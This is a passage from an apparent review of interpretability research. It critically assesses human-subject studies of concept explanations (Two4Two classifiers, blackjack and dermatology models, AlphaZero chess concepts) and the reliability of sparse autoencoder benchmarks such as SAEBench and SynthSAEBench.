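- The counterfactual display showed animals changing step by step as the score changed. This was possible because the researchers could run the classifier backwards, from activations to images. They added multiples of the class's weight vector to an activation and turned the result back into a picture.
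- The concept display showed five example images in each row, with the regions that corresponded to a discovered concept highlighted.

Participants then marked each attribute as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. Of the 240 online workers who finished, the researchers excluded 48 whose written reasons were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The table gives the share of correct answers among the other 192, along with how often changing the attribute reversed the classifier's answer:

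| Attribute | Answers reversed | Plain display | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 2.3% to 3.6% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | – | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

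The plain display beat the concepts by a wide margin (p < 0.001). The small difference between the plain display and the counterfactuals could easily be due to chance. The exclusions probably made the concepts look better than they were, because the researchers removed 21 of the 80 people who saw concepts but only 9 of the 80 who saw the plain display.

### Why the concepts did so badly

Guessing would give 50%, and calling every attribute irrelevant would give 40%. People who saw concepts did worse than either, so the concepts must have misled them. About 81% thought the background mattered, and only 46% thought the leg position did. A result this far below chance on every attribute is unusual enough to be worth replicating.

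The highlighting is probably part of the explanation. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One participant ruled out leg position because the highlights always covered at least the whole animal, not just the legs and part of the spine. Highlighting also can't separate colour from shape, since both are properties of the same blocks. Before collecting data, Sixt and colleagues had predicted that concepts would do worse than the plain display for this reason.

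The concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's logit. Sixt and colleagues adapted ICE, which normally uses NMF, but their network's activations included negative numbers, so they used a matrix factorisation that allows them. They extracted ten concepts from a layer about halfway through the network and kept the five that correlated most with the logit. These correlations were 0.21 to 0.34, so even the best concept accounted for only about 12% of the logit's variance.

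The type of network may have made this worse, because a network that can run backwards has to preserve the details of the image, whether or not they matter to the class. Changing the background altered the network's activations slightly more than changing the animal's colour did. For a method that finds concepts by rebuilding activations, a background concept should therefore be at least as useful as a colour concept.

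Because the concepts were only weakly related to the output, the researchers reasonably chose not to label them as evidence for either animal. As a result, people saw what the network detected but not how it affected the answer. The plain display, by contrast, showed the classifier's scores. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this way of extracting and presenting concepts, but weaker evidence against discovered concepts in general.

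The plain display also can't distinguish the attributes the classifier uses from those that merely vary with its score, and this test couldn't reveal that weakness. Since round blocks and outward legs usually appeared together, the Stretchy columns would have contained many round blocks even if the classifier had ignored shape. Most people would probably then have wrongly called shape relevant. A harder test would include an attribute that correlates with the class but that the classifier ignores.

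Counterfactuals are better suited to that problem, but they must not change irrelevant attributes. Here they changed the background by only 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants mentioned the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

### Would newer methods find the biases?

CRAFT helped people predict the husky classifier's outputs, but that classifier relied on the background, which is easy to highlight. CRAFT could well work poorly on Two4Two, because a small crop may not show where the legs are relative to the spine. HU-MCD, which first cuts images into objects, might return the whole animal as a single concept.

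Sparse autoencoders seem more promising. If one latent were active for red animals and another for round blocks, the red-animal examples would share a colour but vary in shape, and people could see what they had in common without highlighting. Showing examples with low concept scores for contrast, along with each concept's effect on the output, would also help. These ideas would be fairly cheap to test, since Sixt and colleagues published their materials and estimate that comparing one new method with the plain display would cost about £1,400.

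About four in ten people missed the colour bias with the plain display, which leaves room for improvement. Schuessler and colleagues had earlier tested a similar display with 30 participants, of whom only 43% found a colour bias and 47% found a rotation bias.

Both experiments also gave participants a list of possible biases. This made the answers easy to mark, but someone checking a real model has to think of the possibilities first. Concept discovery might help more with that step, because it can draw attention to something nobody would have listed.

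### Working alongside a model

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested whether concepts help people make decisions with a model's advice. Their results apply only indirectly to discovered concepts, because the models learned from concepts that people had defined and labelled. These concept bottleneck models first predict the concepts and then use those predictions to choose an answer.

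Some participants could also move a slider to change a concept's score and see whether the model's answer changed. Others had both the sliders and heatmaps of the regions behind each concept.

In one experiment, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology judged whether each of ten images showed a melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten images, and the doctors' average accuracy was 78.3%. Doctors who saw heatmaps averaged 81.7% and those who didn't averaged 75.0%, but the difference could be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.09). Doctors who used the sliders did about as well as those who didn't. Every doctor saw concepts, and none worked without the model, so the experiment can't show whether concepts helped.

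The other experiment did have groups without concepts. In it, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack. They played the first game alone and the rest with suggestions from a model. One model chose the best move for 98.9% of its test images. The researchers made the other less reliable by training it on cards with some unfamiliar designs, and it was right 81.3% of the time. The table shows how often players made the best move:

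| Explanation | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Concepts, sliders and heatmaps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Concepts, sliders and heatmaps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

In the first game, without a model, players made the best move 74.4% of the time. Part of the later improvement may therefore come from practice.

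Concepts alone improved accuracy (p = 0.042), but the evidence is weak because the test was one-tailed (the usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08) and the researchers ran several other tests. Using the sliders made no significant difference. Furby and colleagues describe a trend towards higher accuracy among people who intervened, but overall accuracy was 83.3% for those people and 84.7% for people who didn't intervene.

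Even the best group did worse than the more accurate model on its test images. Players would probably have made better moves by following every suggestion without looking at the concepts. To show that a person and a model work well together, a study should compare them with both the model alone and the person alone.

Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model as a stand-in for trust. Concepts raised agreement from 79.8% to 84.5% for the more accurate blackjack model and from 70.4% to 73.9% for the less accurate one. Ideally, an explanation would raise agreement when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong, but these averages combine the two cases.

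Agreement is also a poor measure of trust because people can match a good model just by knowing the right answer, as in the prediction tests. A doctor who is right on 78% of images and a model that is right on 70% would agree on about 61% if their mistakes were unrelated, and on more if they tended to be right on the same images.

Doctors agreed with the model on 81.8% of the images for which they didn't use the sliders, but when they did use them, only 65.6% of their diagnoses matched the model's original answer. Furby and colleagues conclude that intervening helped doctors adjust their trust to the model's accuracy. But doctors may have used the sliders mainly when they already doubted the model, in which case using them didn't cause the doubt.

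Corrections often made the concept scores more accurate without improving the model's answer, which may be the most relevant finding for discovered concepts. In the dermatology experiment, only 14 of 93 interventions changed the answer. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models rely on different concepts from people. If so, even a clearly named concept can mislead someone who assumes that the model weighs it as they would. Interventions can work elsewhere. Furby and colleagues mention a recommender system, based partly on automatically generated concepts, whose suggestions became 20% to 47% more accurate when people edited the concept values.

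### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A model that is better than people at a task might have concepts that people could learn from. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered. They then looked for a sparse vector v such that

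v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

at each step t, where z⁺ₜ is the activation in the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the activation in a worse one. The concept score is therefore higher throughout the plan that AlphaZero prefers. For concepts that represent something to avoid, the inequality is reversed. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

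They then removed concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn. This version chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, with the final version's moves as the answers, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they also improved more on random test positions. The selected positions may therefore be good training material in general, as well as a way to teach a specific concept.

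The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions.

A concept passed if its novelty score was positive for every tested value of k, and this removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. A positive score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people could already know the concept if it mainly arises in positions they rarely reach.

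Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles the players solved before and after studying the solutions, and never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

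| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, and the overall score nearly doubled. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32, because scores are whole numbers and two fell. The p-value is therefore at least about 0.02, so the improvement is probably real but less certain than the paper suggests.

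It is much less clear that the players learned the concepts. No control group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so the solutions may simply have taught the players to look for more surprising moves, although Schut and colleagues think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance. A study could address both problems without recruiting more world champions by teaching each player half of the concepts and testing each player on all the concepts before and after.

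The players' comments suggest that they learned something, but don't show what it was. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, which later allowed a queen sacrifice. In another puzzle for the same concept, it made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice. One grandmaster improved on this concept from none out of four to two out of four, and called an idea in one of the puzzles useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common.

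### What each design can show

The experiments differ in what they kept the same:

| Experiment | Comparison | Kept the same | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two4Two | People with different explanations | Classifier, number of images and questions | Only some displays showed the classifier's scores |
| Blackjack | People with different explanations | Game, and the model within each half of the study | Players chose whether to use the sliders |
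| Chess | The same people before and after teaching | Players and concepts | The puzzles, and the players' practice |

The Two4Two experiment is the best of the three for comparing explanations, because the researchers assigned people to the displays at random and knew the right answers. But a good result on such a test wouldn't show that people make better decisions. Someone may know that a classifier relies on colour without knowing whether it is wrong about a particular image. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, people judged a model to be fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

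Doing well with a model's help doesn't show that people understand the model either. A blackjack player could improve by copying a reliable model without knowing how it counts an ace. The player might also do no better than before once the model is switched off, so a test of learning has to measure performance without it.

The chess experiment measured how well grandmasters performed without help, but its scoring can't distinguish learning chess from learning to predict AlphaZero. This matters little if AlphaZero's moves are the best ones. But the scoring couldn't reveal flaws in AlphaZero, because a grandmaster who picked up one of its mistakes would score higher.

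## When the measures disagree

PCA rebuilds a network's activations more accurately than k-means, but its concepts are less stable. CRAFT's concepts made a husky classifier much easier for people to predict and a fox classifier, if anything, harder. When two measures rank concept sets differently, there are three possible reasons:

- They measure different properties, and each may be right about its own.
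- At least one of them is noisy, so the ranking would change if someone repeated the measurement.
- At least one of them is invalid, meaning that its score doesn't track the property it is supposed to measure.

Two checks help to tell these apart:

| Reason | Repeat the measurements and average them | Score concept sets of known quality |
|---|---|---|
| Different properties | The disagreement remains | Each measure tracks its own property |
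| Noise | The disagreement shrinks | The averaged scores track quality |
| Invalidity | The disagreement remains | At least one measure fails |

It makes sense to check for noise before validity, because a valid measure can fail a validity check by chance. Validity also depends on the claim being tested. The automated interpretability score is a fair test of whether a description predicts a latent's activity, but a poor test of whether the network learned anything, since Heap and colleagues got similar scores from random networks.

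### Measuring agreement between rankings

Suppose we score four sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on interpretability and steering:

| SAE | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Kendall's rank correlation looks at every pair of SAEs and asks whether both measures prefer the same one:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

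Both measures rank A and B above C and D, so four of the six pairs are in the same order. The other two pairs, A and B and C and D, are in opposite orders, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is 0.6 for the same four SAEs, so one can't compare a Kendall figure from one study directly with a Spearman figure from another. For normally distributed data, a Spearman correlation of 0.44 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.30.

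### Interpretability and steering

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares these two properties in 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity. The sparsest SAEs had about 50 active latents per token and the densest about 820.

For each SAE, the researchers picked 100 latents at random from the 1,000 they had scored for interpretability. They added each latent's vector, scaled to six different strengths, to the model's activations while it answered ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

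Kendall's correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

We should expect a gap between interpretability scores and steering results, because the score depends on which texts activate a latent, while steering depends on how the latent's vector changes the output. The reputation latent described earlier, for example, has a poor interpretability score but could still steer well. Guo and colleagues proved that activity alone can't determine an intervention's effect, so the two measures could disagree even if both were perfectly precise.

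The size of the correlation is harder to interpret, partly because sparsity may affect both scores. Among SAEs with the same sparsity, the average correlation was only 0.165, and its interval included zero. But the correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative for the two densest groups. Each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs. Still, the results for sparse SAEs matter more, because an explanation with hundreds of active latents per token is of little use. For sparse SAEs, interpretability may be a decent guide to steering.

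The paper also gives an overall correlation of 0.25, which is meant to control for SAE design. It averages results from groups of SAEs that share a type, a sparsity level or a language model. But the group sizes show that the SAEs in each group shared only one of these factors, so the control is weak.

Noise probably lowers the correlation. The average steering score was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, depending on the model. Any score above zero is at least 1, so at most 17% of answers scored above zero. Each SAE also had its own random set of concepts, and some sets may have been easier than others. However, the concepts to be expressed apparently came from the same automated descriptions, which would raise the correlation because a bad description would hurt both scores.

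### Does the correlation vanish for the best latents?

To find latents that steer well, the researchers then amplified each latent and measured the change in the model's confidence, defined as the average negative log-probability of the most likely next tokens. They ranked latents by the size of the change, tried several subsets, and kept the subset that steered best for each SAE. The average steering score rose to between 0.29 and 0.40.

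They report that the link between interpretability and utility disappears after this selection, with a correlation of −0.069. But this figure relates an SAE's interpretability to the percentage by which selection improved its steering, not to how well the selected latents steered. The two can give opposite answers:

| SAE | Interpretability | Steering before selection | Steering after selection | Gain |
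|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 200% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |

B is more interpretable and steers better both before and after selection, but has the smaller gain. The same improvement is a smaller percentage gain for an SAE that started well, so if interpretable SAEs tend to start well, the correlation between interpretability and gain will be too low. The interpretability scores were also averaged over whole SAEs, not just the selected latents. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the latents that steer best. Testing that would require correlating interpretability and steering scores across those latents.

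### Scoring one autoencoder five times

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the measures in *SAEBench*, the benchmark that supplied the interpretability scores above. Besides automated interpretability, they were:

- Sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a labelled concept, such as a profession, from only a few latents. It uses five datasets.
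- sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing with 113 datasets and a more careful way of fitting the classifier.
- RAVEL, which edits latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away.
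- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether that classifier suffers more than related ones.

To measure noise, Chanin scored a single SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Multiplying by 2.78, the appropriate value for a 95% test with five runs, gives the smallest difference one should take seriously:

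| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

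With 50 latents, one SAE's TPP score would need to be nearly twice another's for a single comparison to mean much. Most of the other measures appear more precise.

However, this test covers only the noise from scoring. Anyone who claims that a new type of SAE is better also has to consider luck in training. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, using three training seeds for each variant. Of 34 measures and settings, only seven separated the variants by more than chance: four based on reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL's overall score. For several others, including sparse probing with one latent, each seed produced a different winner, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner more or less at random.

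### Why agreement fell from 0.44 to 0.08

Chanin also compared the rankings that different measures produced. The average Spearman correlation between measures was 0.44 for four SAEs chosen to be very different from one another and 0.08 for the four similar variants.

This doesn't require the measures to be about different things. Imagine that every measure equals an SAE's true quality plus independent noise. The correlation between two measures is then

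Q / (Q + N),

where Q is the variance in true quality and N is the variance of the noise. If the SAEs become more alike while the noise stays the same, Q shrinks and the correlation falls. Going from 0.44 to 0.08 takes only a threefold reduction in the spread of true quality. This treats Spearman's correlation as an ordinary one, but the point doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Among the similar SAEs, sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. This supports the noise explanation, because it is hard to think of a real property that would reverse the ranking. But noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since the measures agreed far from perfectly even among very different SAEs. With only four types of SAE in each group, the correlations are rough estimates.

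Repeating a measurement can also fail to expose a problem. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) studied tests that ablate a latent and record the change in the model's next-token predictions. Researchers usually do this at the token where the latent is most active, but that token can differ between SAEs. Among six SAEs that started from the same weights and differed only in how they were trained, matching latents peaked at the same token in 13.9% of comparisons, against 3.5% expected by chance, so most comparisons measured the effects at different tokens.

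When Noël instead measured every SAE at the same tokens, the share of variance due to SAEs differing on particular latents fell from 7.6% to about zero in one language model and from 11.9% to 2.4% in another. Using more text made the original problem worse, because there were more tokens on which the SAEs could differ. The corrected comparison includes only latents that were active at a common token in all six SAEs, and those may be unusually consistent. Still, using the same tokens for every SAE takes almost no extra effort and removes a source of false disagreement.

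### Measures that get worse with training

A quality score should generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin scored 28 checkpoints of each of four very different SAEs, saved during 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 500 ablated latents, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its usual setting of ten latents.

If a measure's score falls during training, that doesn't prove the measure is invalid. Training minimises reconstruction error, and an SAE could conceivably get better at reconstruction while its latents become harder to separate. Ruling this out requires knowing the true features, which is possible only with artificial data.

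In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data for this purpose. Each activation has 768 numbers and is generated from about 34 of 16,384 known concept vectors. To make the data more realistic than earlier versions, they made a few concepts common and most rare, let some occur together, and arranged 10,880 of them in trees. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because a real model probably has more concepts than any SAE can hold.

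With these data, one can calculate how close the learned vectors are to the true ones. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them, wrote artificial versions of three of the benchmark's tests, and compared the test scores with the closeness of the vectors:

| Measure | Setting | Spearman correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one true concept | 1 latent | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of concepts | 16 latents | 0.87 |
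| TPP | 10 latents | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 latents | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 latents | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 latents | −0.64 |

Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with true concept vectors and true scores. At SCR's usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one, which is clear evidence that SCR is invalid at that setting. A plausible reason for the negative correlation at 500 latents is that a good SAE needs only one latent for the unwanted concept, so the other 499 ablations remove information the classifier needs.

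TPP's correlation of 0.60 is less reassuring than it looks. As a control, Chanin ran the test on rare concepts that the SAEs had too few latents to represent. A good measure should show no correlation there, but TPP's was 0.71.

Sparse probing held up best, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between an SAE's vectors and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable measure tested, though it also had trouble separating variants of the same design. The artificial data can't be used to test automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real language.

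### Do trained autoencoders beat partly random ones?

The correct concepts in real activations are unknown, but researchers can train SAEs that ought to be worse and check whether the measures score them lower. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three restricted versions alongside ordinary SAEs. The first had its decoder vectors fixed at random values, and the second had its encoder vectors fixed the same way. In the third, the decoder vectors could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

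The paper concludes that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. It gives 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. Each comparison uses the baseline that did best on that measure. The detailed results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B look less even:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
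|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline did as well as the trained SAEs on every measure. Across two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on sparse probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, though the gaps are much smaller than one would hope for between learned and partly random concepts.

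The nearly fixed decoder can also change more than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 in another direction, and training can set that direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true concept has practically no chance of lying within any latent's permitted range, but a latent can still move towards a concept, up to a cosine of about 0.6. The SAE's encoder is also fully trained, and automated interpretability scores depend only on when a latent is active. This SAE's score of 0.88 therefore shows that interpretability scores are insensitive to errors in the decoder, not that a mostly random SAE has interpretable latents. With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gets 0.5.

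Some of the apparent ties may come from the measures themselves. A gap of 0.03 in sparse probing with one latent is below Chanin's threshold of 0.035 for comparing two single scores, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds. RAVEL has a different problem. Its score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One of the fixed-decoder SAEs explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance, yet still scored 0.485. We can therefore learn very little about SAEs from ties in those settings.

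Korznikov and colleagues also ran an experiment with artificial data that had 3,200 true concepts in only 100 dimensions. When some concepts were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered 7% to 9% of the concepts, nearly all of them common ones. This is good evidence that an SAE can score well on reconstruction while failing to recover most of the concepts.

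Later work suggests that some tests can distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), SAEs with fixed random decoders do markedly worse than trained ones at controlling a known circuit that a language model uses to identify who received something in a sentence. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match entries in different databases, such as two lists of anatomical terms. It replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same size and sparsity. The random version did worse than the plain activations on every task, and clearly worse than the trained SAE. This baseline was easier to beat than those of Korznikov and colleagues because no part of its encoder or decoder had adapted to the data. But both results fit Korznikov and colleagues' own interpretation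 of the sanity checks, that the problem is with the usual evaluations and not necessarily with SAEs.

### Scoring mixtures and duplicates together

Another response is to ask what a concept set is for and derive the measures from that. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose that latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units" that match concepts one to one. They derive five criteria from this: latents shouldn't mix concepts, duplicate one another or go unused; the set should cover every concept; and few latents should be active at once.

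An SAE has to be judged on all the criteria together because it can do better on one by doing worse on another. Suppose the model has three concepts. With two latents, the SAE must either mix two concepts or leave one out. With four, it must either duplicate a concept or leave a latent unused. A benchmark that penalises only unused latents will give a higher score to the SAE that duplicates a concept.

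Zhang and Wang also object to giving every latent equal weight. They define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation,

ρᵢ = |cᵢ| / Σⱼ |cⱼ|,

where cᵢ is the latent's score, and average it over inputs. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of the total activation, although the dictionaries had thousands of latents. If those ten are misleading, so is a good part of every explanation.

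To test for mixed concepts, a language model is given a latent's description and three texts with low, medium and high activation, and asked to put the texts in order of activation. Guessing would be right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model's accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is statistically clear but small, and it appeared in only about two thirds of the SAEs.

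The result for duplicates is stronger. Two latents counted as near-duplicates if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

Some near-duplicate latents are active on different inputs, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet their decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one raised the logit of the same word by a similar amount. A person reading their descriptions would take them for separate concepts with separate roles. A test based only on when latents are active would miss the duplication, as would a test only for unused latents.

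The framework gives a good reason for measuring both problems, but a dominant latent isn't necessarily important. Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but their formula measures only how active a latent is. The fence latent in the toy wolf classifier could be highly active and still have no effect on the answer. They acknowledge that their criteria don't settle whether later layers use a latent, so anyone who wants to explain a model's decisions also needs to intervene on the latent and check whether the output changes.

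### Choosing measures by use

If measures disagree because they capture different properties, looking for a single best concept set may be pointless. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of latents that track which language a text is in. Removing this information improves search across languages, since a French and a German text on the same subject should match, but getting the model to answer in French requires strengthening it. A general score therefore couldn't show whether such latents are good.

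Tests based on use can also compare discovered concepts with methods that don't involve them, which a benchmark that only ranks SAEs against each other cannot do. In one study that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers controlled a model's output language by adding the difference between its average activations for two languages. This scored 84.5, while the same approach with SAE latents scored 42.3. The two versions edited different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the lower score.

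Measuring success on a task doesn't show why a concept succeeds. A latent can be an excellent detector of harmful requests even if the model never uses it. People also often turn to concept discovery when they don't know what they will find, so they can't name the use in advance.

### Building benchmarks with known answers

Testing a measure on a case where the right answer is known can prove the measure wrong. Nobody could have learned from a real language model that SCR ranks a perfect SAE below 11 imperfect ones. Kumar and Ahuja likewise needed a perfect explanation to expose the failures of learned surrogates. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because an SAE that can't find concepts in data built exactly as SAEs assume is unlikely to find them in a real model. Training each SAE for the test takes 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

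Passing a test on artificial data is weaker evidence than failing one. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the concepts when all were equally common. But on real activations, the gap between partly random and trained SAEs was about as small for TopK as for other types. The results also depend on how researchers build the artificial data. When Chanin varied the artificial model, the correlation between SCR at its usual setting and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

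The argument is also slightly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their data are realistic partly because Matryoshka SAEs do well on them, as they do on *SAEBench*. Chanin then uses the data to show that parts of *SAEBench* are unreliable. The argument still holds if it relies on the measures that passed the audit, but evidence from outside the benchmark would make it stronger.

The two approaches are more compatible than the debate suggests, since researchers can use known answers to eliminate invalid measures and then choose among the rest based on the intended use. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE also train the three partly random versions on the same data, score them all on whatever measures support the claim, repeat with several seeds, and report the gap for each measure separately. Their SAEs took about 12 hours each to train on one graphics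 processor, so most groups that can train an SAE can also train the extra three.
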